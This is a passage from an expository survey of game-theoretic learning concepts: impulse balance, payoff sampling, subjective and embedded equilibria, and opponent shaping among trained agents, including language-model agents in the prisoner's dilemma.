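Let u be the probability of Up and v the probability of Left. In the Nash equilibrium, each player's mix makes the other indifferent, so u = 1/11 and v = 10/11.

For impulse balance, we first adjust the payoffs. Row can guarantee 9 by playing Down, so a payoff of 10 counts as 9.5. Column can guarantee 8 with either action, so 18 counts as 13 and 9 counts as 8.5. Row then receives an impulse of 9.5 towards Down after (Up, Right), and 0.5 towards Up after (Down, Left). Column receives an impulse of 5 towards Right after (Up, Left), and 0.5 towards Left after (Down, Right). The impulses balance when

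9.5u(1 − v) = 0.5(1 − u)v

5uv = 0.5(1 − u)(1 − v).

The solution is u ≈ 0.068 and v ≈ 0.580. (The 2008 paper prints 0.088 for Up, but its own formula gives 0.068.)

For payoff sampling, Selten and Chmura used six trials of each action. Row's six trials of Down pay at least 54 in total, so Row prefers Up only if Column plays Left in all six trials of Up. Column prefers Right if Row plays Up in at least one of Column's six trials of Right. Ignoring rare ties, u = v⁶ and v = (1 − u)⁶, which gives u ≈ 0.071 and v ≈ 0.643.

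| | Up | Left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | 9% | 91% |
| Quantal response, λ = 8.84 | 7% | 88% |
| Action sampling, seven observations | 6% | 66% |
| Payoff sampling, six trials | 7% | 64% |
| Impulse balance | 7% | 58% |
| Observed | 8% | 69% |

The concepts also make different predictions when a player's own payoffs change. If Row got 20 instead of 10 at (Up, Left), the Nash probability of Up would stay at 1/11, because it depends only on Column's payoffs. Under impulse balance, it would rise from 7 to 19 per cent. Selten and Chmura note that people in experiments tend to choose an action more often when it pays them more.

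### The experiments and their correction

Selten and Chmura recruited 864 students in Bonn and divided them into 108 groups of eight, with four players in each role. Each group played one of 12 games for 200 rounds, with randomly changing opponents. The students knew all the payoffs and saw their opponent's choice after every round. Twelve groups played each of the six constant-sum games, in which the two payoffs always added up to the same total, and six groups played each of the other six games.

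Selten and Chmura measured fit by the squared distance between predicted and observed frequencies. In their published results, this distance averaged about 0.010 for both impulse balance and payoff sampling, 0.012 for action sampling, 0.028 for quantal response and 0.032 for Nash equilibrium. About 0.006 of each figure came from differences between groups playing the same game, which no prediction for that game could remove. Selten and Chmura ranked the concepts in the order listed above, although the gap between impulse balance and payoff sampling was not statistically significant.

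The ranking did not hold when Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) checked the calculations. In a comment also titled *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, they reanalysed the data, corrected some errors and found that Nash equilibrium clearly fits worst and that the other four concepts perform about equally well. In an earlier working paper, *A Correction and Re-Examination of 'Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games'* (2009), they called it surprising that such different models were so close in accuracy.

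A correction could help quantal response the most. Selten and Chmura had fitted λ = 8.84, which keeps the predictions close to Nash equilibrium. Brunner and colleagues made four estimates of λ for different sets of games, including these 12, and none was above 3.62. In the game above, λ = 1 would predict Left 63 per cent of the time instead of 88.

Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in their reply, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, accepted the corrections but thought that "no differentiation" among the four went too far. Their new tests gave these results:

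| Comparison | All games | Constant-sum games | Other games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impulse balance and the two sampling concepts | No significant difference | Sampling better | Impulse balance better |
| Impulse balance and quantal response | No significant difference | No significant difference | Impulse balance better |
| Payoff sampling and quantal response | Payoff sampling better | Payoff sampling better | No significant difference |
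| Action sampling and quantal response | Action sampling better, at the 10% level only | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Nash equilibrium clearly ranks last, and payoff sampling has a modest advantage over quantal response. No concept is best overall, because the ranking depends on the type of game.

The two teams also disagreed about why impulse balance does well. Brunner and colleagues gave the other non-Nash concepts the same double weight on losses and found that they then outperformed impulse balance on data from earlier experiments. Selten and colleagues replied that this result came from a single game. In their own 12 games, the same change made Nash equilibrium and both sampling concepts fit worse. This is a good reason to doubt that loss aversion alone explains the success of impulse balance.

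The fitted parameters of the other three concepts vary widely, which is a more serious problem. Across Brunner and colleagues' four estimates, λ ranged from 0 to 3.62, the action sample from 1 to 12 observations, and the payoff sample from 1 to 6 trials. A value fitted to one set of games is therefore a poor guide to the next. Impulse balance has no parameter to fit, so it makes a definite prediction in advance.

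### Do players reach the balance point?

Selten and Chmura's data can't resolve this. The observed frequencies were closer to the predictions of four of the five concepts in the second hundred rounds than in the first hundred, while impulse balance fitted both halves equally well. The experiment may have ended before the frequencies settled.

In theory, play in these games converges easily if only a few players revise their choices at a time. In the game above, as Left becomes more common, Row's side chooses Up more often, and as Up becomes more common, Column's side chooses Left less often. These responses produce a cycle, as in matching pennies, but revising players also move each side's frequency directly towards the value that the rule prescribes, which damps the cycle. Play therefore spirals in to the balance point from any starting frequencies, whereas under the replicator dynamic in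 matching pennies every pair of strategies is chain recurrent. The damping disappears if everyone revises at once. With payoff sampling, small deviations from the balance point in this game would then nearly triple every two rounds.

People may not be following a concept's rule even when it predicts their frequencies well. Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012), in *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, turned the concepts into learning models and tested them on the same 864 students. In one model, impulse-matching learning, a player adds up past impulses towards each action and chooses each action with probability proportional to its total. Against an opponent with steady frequencies, this leads to the impulse balance frequencies. In simulations, this model and action-sampling learning both matched the students' overall frequencies better than two established learning models did.

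Predicting each student's next choice was harder. Self-tuning EWA, an established model that also accounts for how quickly opponents seem to be changing, did this best. Only self-tuning EWA and impulse-matching learning did better than predicting from the overall frequencies. Learning models based directly on payoff sampling and impulse balance did worse than assuming students chose at random. Payoff sampling is therefore useful for describing where a population ends up, but it is a poor description of how its members decide.

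More recent evidence from a different kind of game favours the idea behind impulse balance. Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025) ran experiments on Selten's Horse, a three-player game that Selten had used to introduce trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, a refinement of Nash equilibrium in which strategies must remain best replies when others make rare mistakes. Players' choices gave very little support to perfect equilibrium. Learning direction theory, which assumes only that people shift towards whatever would have earned them more last time, fitted much better. The impulse balance point is itself one of the perfect equilibria, so the two theories' predictions about where play should end up partly overlap.

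### Dominated actions can survive

Payoff samplers can keep choosing an action that is worse whatever the others do. In *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, Sethi (2000) studied a population in which newcomers try each action once and then keep the best. In one example, each player starts with 2 and can give away nothing, one unit or two units. For each unit given, the giver loses 1 and the other player gains 3. Giving nothing is always better for the giver, so the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to give nothing.

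Suppose a small share ε of the population gives something. A newcomer who tries giving one unit meets a giver with probability ε and then gets at least 4. In the other two trials, the newcomer probably meets people who give nothing, and so gets at most 2. The same thing can happen when the newcomer tries giving two units. About 2ε of newcomers therefore become givers, twice the existing share, so the Nash equilibrium is unstable. The population can instead settle with 52 per cent giving nothing, 28 per cent giving one unit and 20 per cent giving two. The replicator dynamic would eliminate both kinds of giving.

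Newcomers mistakenly credit their own action with a payoff that came from meeting a generous partner. When they try each action only once, this mistake isn't enough to sustain cooperation in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. If a share p cooperates, a newcomer chooses cooperation only after meeting a cooperator when testing cooperation and a defector when testing defection. This happens with probability p(1 − p), which is less than p, so cooperation dies out.

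### Two trials in the prisoner's dilemma

Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2020) found in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* that the result changes if each action gets two trials. With the payoffs in the running example, two trials of cooperation bring a total of 0, 3 or 6, and two trials of defection bring 2, 6 or 10, depending on how many cooperators the player meets.

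When almost everyone defects, a player usually gets a total of 0 from testing cooperation and 2 from testing defection, so it defects. But if it meets one cooperator while testing cooperation, that total rises to 3 and it cooperates. This can happen in either of the two trials, so the probability is about 2p, where p is the share of cooperators. If 1 per cent of the population cooperates, about 2 per cent of those revising choose to cooperate, so cooperation spreads.

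To find where it stops, let q be the share who defect. Cooperation wins in two ways:

- The trials of defection meet no cooperator and the trials of cooperation meet at least one. The probability is q²(1 − q²).
- The totals tie at 6 and the player picks cooperation. With ties split evenly, the probability is (1 − q)³q.

At the balance point, these must add up to 1 − q, the share already cooperating. Dividing by 1 − q gives

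2q³ − q² + q − 1 = 0,

so q ≈ 0.739 and about 26 per cent cooperate. If tied players always defected, the share would be 25 per cent, and if they always cooperated, it would be 28 per cent. The population reaches this point from any mixture of the two actions.

This is far from a Nash equilibrium. Cooperators average 0.78 per round and defectors 2.04, so every cooperator would gain by switching. Yet the population averages 1.71, compared with 1 if everyone defected.

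More trials remove the effect:

| Trials of each action | Total from cooperating, having met one cooperator | Total from defecting, having met none | Long-run cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 13%, with ties split evenly |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0% |

Different payoffs can also return the population to full defection. This would happen if a lone cooperator got −2 instead of 0, because an agent that tried cooperating twice and met one cooperator would then earn a total of only 1.

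Arigapudi and colleagues state the general condition after rescaling the payoffs so that mutual defection yields 0 and mutual cooperation yields 1. Let l be the loss from cooperating alone and g the extra gain from defecting alone. With k ≥ 2 trials, full defection is stable if l is above 1/(k − 1) and unstable if l is below it. If both g and l are below 1/(k − 1), the cooperating share settles between 28 and 50 per cent. The payoffs in the running example have l = 1/2 and g = 1.

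Among the other stationary concepts, action sampling and impulse balance predict full defection, because defection is the best reply to every sample and every impulse points towards it. Quantal response can predict any cooperation rate above 0 and up to one half, depending on λ. With λ = 1 and the running payoffs, it predicts 23 per cent.

Arigapudi and colleagues compare their predictions with a survey of 29 laboratory sessions of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which 37 per cent of choices were cooperative. They think people probably make only two or three trials, which would produce 24 to 33 per cent cooperation when l is low enough and none otherwise. The match is weaker than they suggest, because the median l in those sessions was 1, exactly the threshold above which cooperation should vanish with two trials. Their better evidence is that cooperation fell as l rose but did not depend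 on g, whereas quantal response predicts that it falls as either rises.

### A rule that an opponent knows

These concepts describe naive learners. Players lose little by being naive in a large population with random matching, but in a lasting relationship, an opponent who knows their learning rule can exploit it, much as an optimiser can exploit a predictable no-regret learner.

In the experimental game above, suppose Row follows impulse balance and Column knows this. At the balance point, Column plays Left 58 per cent of the time and averages 8.82. If Column instead plays Left 81 per cent of the time, Row's impulses balance when Row plays Up 18 per cent of the time, and Column averages 9.01. Row could have held Column to 8.91 by playing its Nash strategy.

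Payoff samplers are even more vulnerable. Suppose one tests cooperation twice and then defection twice in the prisoner's dilemma, and permanently adopts the better action. An opponent who knows the order of the tests can cooperate during the first two and defect during the last two. The sampler gets a total of 6 from cooperation and 2 from defection, so it adopts cooperation. The opponent can then defect and get 5 in every round.

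Selten and Chmura expect people to behave differently when the same two opponents play each other repeatedly, because players then worry about being predictable. A balance point might still predict how a naive learner responds to a shaper's fixed policy, as in the calculation for Column. But under mutual shaping, neither player follows the rule that defines the balance point.

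## Equilibria in which each player's beliefs are never contradicted

To shape another player, a player needs some belief about how the other responds. When both players are shaping, neither can form this belief by assuming that the other follows a simple behavioural rule. Some game theorists therefore allow any beliefs, as long as each player responds well to its own beliefs and never observes anything that contradicts them.

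Fudenberg and Levine's version of this idea is self-confirming equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, used a close relative, subjective equilibrium, to work out where rational learning leads. It has two conditions:

- Each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others.
- Each player's beliefs, combined with its own strategy, give every course of play its true probability.

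The second condition doesn't constrain beliefs about play that never happens. For example, the two suspicious copiers are wrong only about what would happen if one of them cooperated, which neither ever does.

Kalai and Lehrer proved that in a repeated game where players know their own payoffs and see all actions, every subjective equilibrium produces the same play as some Nash equilibrium. With two players, this holds because play would stay the same, and both beliefs would be true, if each player used the strategy that the other believes it uses.

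### The grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, in its two-player form, concerns an infinitely repeated game with discounting. Each player knows its own payoffs and plays a best response to its beliefs about the other's strategy. The players' beliefs contain a grain of truth if each assigns positive probability to the strategy the other is actually using. If so, both eventually predict future play accurately and play arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. A strategy can itself be a learning rule, so the theorem still applies when players change their behaviour as they learn.

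Suppose Column's true strategy is deterministic and Row gives it a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. Row's beliefs must then always give the full sequence of Column's moves a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Each time Column makes a move that Row thought had a probability of one half or less, the sequence's probability falls by at least half. Ten such moves would take it below 1 in 1,000, so Row can be surprised in this way at most nine times, however long the game lasts.

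The condition is hard to meet when players model each other. Suppose that in the running prisoner's dilemma, with δ = 0.9, each player thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate unconditionally or to play tit-for-tat. Each player's best response is to defect in the first round to find out which strategy the other is using, since defecting against an unconditional cooperator gives a payoff of 5 in every round. So both players defect in the first round, which each had thought the other would never do.

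We could add this testing strategy to the list of possibilities, but that would change the players' beliefs and therefore their best responses, and the new best responses might also be missing from the list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop as the core of the problem. A solution needs a set of hypotheses that already contains the best responses to beliefs over that set.

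John Nachbar showed in 1997 that in many repeated games, if players can learn to predict a sufficiently varied set of strategies, their best responses fall outside that set. In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young found simple games in which rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium.

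Suppose each player's payoffs in matching pennies change slightly at random, once, before play begins. In equilibrium, both players must still choose almost at random. But a short-sighted player who isn't exactly indifferent has one best action and takes it. An opponent who learned to predict that action would win every round, and the player would then have a reason to change.

### Reflective oracles

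A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. One can ask it whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above some number q. It must answer correctly unless the probability equals q, in which case it may answer at random.

This exception prevents a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the exception allows either answer.

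Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that such oracles exist as mathematical objects. Jan Leike and colleagues then used them to define a large class of environments that includes Bayesian players reasoning about that same class, so the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. These results show that the loop has a consistent solution, but not that a real agent could compute it. A program can approximate some reflective oracles through guesses that eventually converge, but it cannot compute them exactly.

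### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that are uncertain about their own behaviour as well as everyone else's. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole "universe", including how the agent itself will act. After every round, the agent uses both its own action and what it saw to update its beliefs.

Within each universe the players choose independently. But the agent doesn't know which universe it is in, and its own action is evidence about which one it is. If it considers only two universes possible, one where both players cooperate and one where both defect, then choosing to cooperate rules out the second. The agent therefore learns something about the other player's simultaneous choice from its own, without affecting the other player's choice.

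Let ρ(b | h, a) be the probability the agent assigns to the other player's action b, given the history h and its own action a. An embedded best response is a policy that maximises the agent's expected payoff under ρ. An ordinary best response uses a prediction that doesn't depend on a.

A subjective embedded equilibrium has the same two conditions as a subjective equilibrium, but with embedded best responses in place of ordinary ones. If an agent is certain to cooperate, the probability of the other agent's action given that the first defects is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Meulemans and colleagues define it using a sequence of beliefs that give every action positive probability and approach the agent's actual beliefs.

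For example, suppose an agent gives probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection, and let ε shrink to zero. However small ε is, the agent expects the other player to defect if it defects itself. It therefore compares a payoff of 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a single round.

Other ways of filling the gap give different answers. With the running payoffs:

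| Outcome of a single round | When it is a subjective embedded equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | Each thinks that if it defected, the other would defect with probability at least 1/2 |
| Both defect | Each thinks that if it cooperated, the other would cooperate with probability at most 1/3 |
| One cooperates alone | Never, because defecting guarantees the cooperator at least 1 |

In any single-round game with known payoffs, some beliefs support a given pair of actions unless a player has an action that guarantees it a higher payoff than that pair gives. This is the condition for general metarationality from Howard's metagames. Howard's players needed visible, binding policies to meet it, but here the players need only suitable beliefs about actions they never take.

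### Shared beliefs about deviations

In an embedded equilibrium, the players know each other's policies and share a distribution q over the universes that could arise, given how similar the agents are. This shared q replaces the beliefs about deviations that each player would otherwise form on its own. For example, a designer who builds both agents from the same model might supply q. Each player uses the true probabilities for actions it sometimes takes, and q for actions it never takes. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, but the converse is false. Nash equilibrium is the special case in which q leaves the other players' strategies unchanged after a deviation.

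The idea draws on the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, which is a joint probability distribution over the players' actions. Every action with positive probability must maximise the player's expected payoff, conditional on the player taking that action. In the running prisoner's dilemma, one such distribution gives mutual cooperation probability 7/15, mutual defection 4/15, and each outcome with a lone defector 2/15. A player who cooperates expects the other to cooperate with probability 7/9, while a player who defects expects cooperation with probability 1/3. Either action gives the player an expected payoff of 7/3.

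Meulemans and colleagues prove that every dependency equilibrium corresponds to an embedded equilibrium with a mediator who privately recommends actions. In this embedded equilibrium, a player's disobeying is evidence that the other player will act differently too, whereas in an ordinary correlated equilibrium, a player who considers disobeying assumes that the other will still obey.

The main convergence theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which players know their own payoffs and see all actions. Each player's beliefs must give some weight to the true universe, which includes the player's own policy, and some probability to every possible history and action. Then, for any margin ε, play after some finite time is within ε of a subjective embedded equilibrium, with probability above 1 − ε. If all players also start with the same beliefs, play approaches an embedded equilibrium.

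When a player's own action gives it no information about the others' simultaneous actions, the concept reduces to subjective Nash equilibrium, another name for Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium. Some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game then produces the same play, so any new outcomes depend on players treating their own choices as evidence about the others' choices.

### How much evidence does cooperation need?

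Suppose Row thinks that Column is an exact copy of itself with probability c, and otherwise cooperates with probability x whatever Row does. With the running payoffs, cooperating is better in a single round when

c > (1 + x)/(3 + x).

The threshold is 1/3 if a non-copy would certainly defect, and 1/2 if it would certainly cooperate.

Meulemans and colleagues show how agents can reach such a threshold through experience. Unlike programs in a program equilibrium, these agents don't read each other's code. In their game, mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0, so the threshold is 1/2 for every x. The two agents are copies, but neither knows it. They care only about the current round, so fear of retaliation gives them no reason to cooperate.

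Each agent starts with a probability α that the other is a copy. Otherwise it assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from a large set of deterministic policies. A copy is certain to match the agent's moves. An independent policy matches them with a probability m, which falls as the rounds go by. By Bayes' rule,

c = α/(α + (1 − α)m).

Let α be 0.1. Suppose that 5 per cent of independent policies keep defecting for as long as the other player does, and that each round of mutual defection rules out half of the rest.

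| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | c | Next move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.17 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.28 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.40 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.504 | Cooperate |

The agents cooperate from the fifth round onwards. If α were below about 0.048, c would never pass 1/2 and they would defect forever.

If the agents are only near-copies, their cooperation lasts only until the first time one cooperates while the other defects. Both then conclude that they are not copies, and they defect from then on.

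### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist judges an action only by its effects. Row's choice has no effect on Column's simultaneous choice, and defecting gives Row a higher payoff whatever Column does. A causal decision theorist playing as Row therefore defects even against a copy, and regards the correlation between the two players' choices as irrelevant.

Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal decision theory suits an agent that acts on a system from outside, but an embedded agent's deliberation is part of the world it is predicting. If the agent treats its choice as an outside intervention, it discards evidence about similar agents, so it predicts less accurately and defects when cooperating would have given it a higher payoff.

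This reply is convincing for exact copies. If two agents run the same deterministic program on the same inputs, one can't defect while the other cooperates, so the causal theorist is comparing outcomes that can't occur. The reply is less convincing for agents that are only similar, because they might differ in whether they defect. A causal theorist can also accept that cooperators usually meet cooperators and still argue that a particular cooperator would have earned more by defecting. Agents that have settled on cooperation never see what follows a defection, so their experience can't resolve the dispute.

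Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that doesn't treat its actions as evidence, but initially assigns probability α to the hypothesis that its environment copies whatever it does. Two such agents learn to cooperate under the same condition on α. Each comes to believe, falsely, that its cooperation causes the other's, and nothing it observes contradicts this belief. Meulemans and colleagues consider this hypothesis ad hoc, but they defend a large α for the hypothesis that the players are identical, because a world with two identical agents is simpler to describe than one with two different agents.

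### Where a predictive learner can settle

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, developed a practical method based on this theory, called predictive policy improvement, and used it to train agents that learned to cooperate. Each agent has a neural network that predicts its own actions, its observations and its rewards. It chooses action a after history h with probability proportional to

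p(a | h) × exp(βQ(h, a)),

where p is the network's prediction of its own action, Q is the return that the network predicts, and β sets how strongly the agent favours higher returns. The agents play, retrain their networks on the results, and repeat.

Training can settle at a predictive equilibrium, where no agent could predict better given the data that the current networks generate. Weis and colleagues analyse several versions:

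| Version | What it requires | Does it exist? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global | No other parameters would predict better | Not guaranteed for neural networks |
| Local | No small change of parameters would improve prediction, to a first approximation | Yes, if the parameters are confined to a closed, bounded, convex set and the gradients are continuous |
| Mixed | No other random mixture of networks would predict better | Yes, if the parameters are confined to a closed, bounded set and the prediction error is finite and continuous |
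| Perfect | Every prediction is exactly right | Not guaranteed |

They don't prove that training converges to any of these.

A perfect predictive equilibrium is provably consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. If the network already predicts the agent's behaviour exactly, reweighting its predicted probabilities by exp(βQ) must leave them unchanged, so all the actions the agent sometimes takes must have the same predicted return. For actions it never takes, the proof assumes that the agent expects the worst possible rewards. The theorem therefore shows that suitable beliefs exist, but not that the trained network holds them.

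Suppose Row always cooperates, Column always defects, and both networks predict this with certainty. This is a perfect predictive equilibrium, although Row gets 0 in every round and could get 1 by defecting. The update can't make Row defect, because it multiplies the probability of defecting, which is zero. In practice, a network usually gives every action at least a small probability, so learning can move Row away from this equilibrium.

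### Prediction or exclusion

A player that also has to learn its payoffs can hold even more damaging beliefs. It might forever take a safe action that yields 1 because it wrongly believes that an alternative yielding 3 yields nothing. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in their general setting, where agents must learn their rewards from experience, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. The same is true of subjective Nash equilibrium.

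Exploration can shrink the set of these equilibria, because a player that sometimes tries other actions can discover that its beliefs are wrong. Meulemans and colleagues warn that random exploration can be unsafe, and they leave open how their agents should explore.

When players know their payoffs and see every action, the concept excludes play that gives a player less than it could guarantee itself. Predicting which of the remaining outcomes will occur requires knowing the players' initial beliefs. In the example with copies, agents that start with α = 0.04 defect forever, while agents that start with α = 0.1 soon cooperate, and both pairs end up in equilibrium. A designer might know the agents' initial beliefs well enough to tell these cases apart, but an observer who has seen only the first four rounds can't, because both pairs defect in all of them.

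## Where populations of mutually shaping agents end up

Experiments with trained agents let us compare these concepts with actual outcomes. Most of the experiments use the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If players are patient and don't know which round is last, the concepts largely agree about what can be stable:

| Concept | Both cooperate | Both defect | One always exploits the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
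| Nash equilibrium of the repeated game | Yes | Yes | No |
| Active equilibrium | Yes | Yes | No |
| Howard's metaequilibrium | Yes | Yes | No |
| Farsighted stability | Yes | Yes, unless players can move jointly | No |
| Rest points of gradient learning | Yes, as a limit | Yes, as a limit | No |
| Subjective embedded equilibrium | Yes | Yes | Only if players don't know their payoffs |

The fifth row includes the phrase "as a limit" because neither outcome is strictly a stable fixed point. As in the single-round game, a network's parameters keep moving as play approaches either outcome.

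An experiment that ends in mutual cooperation or mutual defection therefore can't distinguish between most of these concepts, but it can show what determines which outcome occurs.

### How extortion turns into cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues (2024) trained agents whose policies consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, as in the LOLA experiments. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. The learning-aware agents maximised their total payoff over a series of updates by a naive learner. They learned to extort the naive learner, even when they began by always defecting.

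Extortion strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012, reward an opponent's cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile. Suppose Row cooperates with probability 5/7 after Column cooperates, and always defects after Column defects. If Column always cooperates, Column averages 3/7 per round and Row averages 9/7. If Column always defects, both soon get 0. A naive Column therefore learns to cooperate, and Row earns more than the 1 per round it would get from mutual cooperation.

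When Meulemans and colleagues then trained two extorters against each other, both became cooperative. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so a patient player gains by cooperating if this raises the other's chance of cooperating in the next round by more than 1/2. Against the extorter above, it raises that chance by 5/7. Two such extorters therefore each have a reason to cooperate more, and that reason grows stronger as the other cooperates more.

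Most starting policies don't provide this incentive. If a player's probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the first exceeds the second by more than 1/2 only one time in eight. Training against naive learners gets an agent past this threshold, because an extorter below it would give its victim no reason to cooperate.

Two extorters are not in Nash equilibrium. With the policy above, they eventually defect forever and get 0 per round, although either could average 3/7 by always cooperating. But some learning rules can leave agents in a similar position. Meulemans and colleagues ran LOLA 64 times for each of several look-ahead lengths. Agents that anticipated only a few naive learning steps by the other player learned to cooperate, while those that anticipated many got low payoffs. The agents that looked 20 steps ahead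 could still extort a new naive learner, so they had not become unconditional defectors but were trying to extort each other. Adding the naive gradient to their updates improved their payoffs.

### Mixed and pure groups

Over 32 runs, Meulemans and colleagues also found that learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with one another when they trained against both naive learners and other learning-aware agents. When they trained only against other learning-aware agents, they stayed at mutual defection.

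The learning-aware agents in these groups shape only the naive learners. When two learning-aware agents meet, each follows the gradient of its own payoff with the other's current policy held fixed. In a group without naive learners, the agents therefore cannot see how their behaviour changes what others learn. The experiment is good evidence that practice at shaping naive learners can lead to cooperation, but it doesn't test two agents that each calculate the other's response to being shaped.

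For two players in the repeated game, Nash equilibrium allows both results. The concept is more useful when applied to the whole training problem, where an agent's payoff combines what it earns from naive learners as they learn and what it earns from other learning-aware agents. Meulemans and colleagues showed numerically that always defecting is not an equilibrium of this larger game, because an agent gains by sometimes rewarding a naive learner that has cooperated. In eight runs that started close to pure defection, agents first learned to shape naive learners and later learned to cooperate with each other.

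Mutual tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium of the larger game either, because an agent that departs from it slightly can shape naive learners faster. The agents that departed from it still cooperated fully with each other.

Training in a mixed group doesn't always lead to cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues repeated the experiment with recurrent neural networks that remembered 20 consecutive games of ten rounds each. Three-quarters of the networks' opponents were naive. Agents trained with the paper's own algorithm, COALA-PG, cooperated with each other, but agents trained with the update rule from an older method, M-FOS, defected. They attribute the defection to the older rule giving too much weight to payoffs in the current game compared with later ones, which hides the benefits of shaping.

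COALA-PG also worked in a simplified version of Clean Up, a game in which two players harvest apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Players can temporarily freeze each other. Agents trained in a mixed group earned more than those trained with the M-FOS rule, shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often.

### Learning about the opponent during the game

The naive learners in these groups update their parameters between games. Weis and colleagues found that agents can cooperate without naive learners if they adapt to their opponents during a game. The games had the same payoffs and lasted 100 rounds. Each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, without being told which kind of opponent it had.

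Over ten runs, agents learned to cooperate with each other, whether they used predictive policy improvement or advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Weis and colleagues tested their explanation in three steps:

1. They trained an agent against random fixed strategies only. It learned to work out which strategy it was facing and to play a best response within the same game.
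2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt. The extorter averaged about 0.9 per round with predictive policy improvement and about 1.25 with A2C.
3. They trained two of these extorters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during a game, and training then reinforced the change.

An agent in the mixed pool is like a naive learner within a game, because it adapts to its opponent, and like a shaper across games, because training rewards it for influencing how opponents adapt.

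Weis and colleagues also trained agents without the fixed strategies. These agents had no need to adapt during a game, and they learned to defect. Agents also defected when told at the start who their opponent was. They could then use one policy against fixed strategies and another against learners, so practice in adapting to fixed strategies no longer affected how they treated learners.

Both results support the explanation, but in the first comparison, removing the fixed strategies also changed the data used to pretrain the predictive policy improvement agents, which may have contributed to their defection. The A2C agents also defected, without any such change.

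Nash equilibrium also does not easily explain cooperation in these games. Every game lasts exactly 100 rounds, so by backward induction the only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round. Weis and colleagues argue that their networks are too small to exploit the fixed ending, so the game approximates an endless one. If so, the Nash prediction depends on what the agents can represent. Metaequilibrium and farsighted stability allow both cooperation and defection either way, because neither concept depends on the number of rounds.

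### Shapers trained against themselves

Agents had learned to cooperate in self-play before anyone had this explanation. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which treats each choice of policy as a move in a larger game. After every game, the agent sees both players' policies and chooses its next policy, while its opponent learns. The agent maximises its total payoff over 100 such updates, so it can shape an opponent without knowing how that opponent learns.

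M-FOS agents extorted the naive learners they trained against. When two M-FOS agents trained together, they reached the best joint outcome and scored higher than pairs of LOLA agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the M-FOS pair's behaviour as similar to tit-for-tat.

Lu and colleagues warned that training two M-FOS agents together is unstable and depends heavily on how they start. They therefore paired every agent with naive learners at first and gradually replaced those with other M-FOS agents. The schedule adapts John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's tracing procedure, a method for choosing among Nash equilibria by starting all players from a common prior belief about how the others will behave. Meulemans and colleagues' results explain that it worked because agents learned to extort before they met other extorters.

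Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, also used a mix of opponents to train a neural network to act as a learning rule. The network spent 40 per cent of its training against itself, 40 per cent against naive learners, and 10 per cent each against opponents that almost always cooperate and almost always defect. The rule came first in self-play among the methods in their tournament. This is weak evidence about self-interested shapers, because in self-play training each agent's reward was the average of both agents' payoffs, so an agent gained nothing by exploiting its copy.

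### Language models that shape each other

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tested shaping on Gemma 2, a language model with about two billion parameters. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Over five runs, two naive learners ended with 1.00 each per round. A shaper that saw a running summary of past play averaged 3.96 against a naive learner, which averaged 0.10. Starting the opponent with a cooperation rate of roughly 25, 50 or 75 per cent made little difference.

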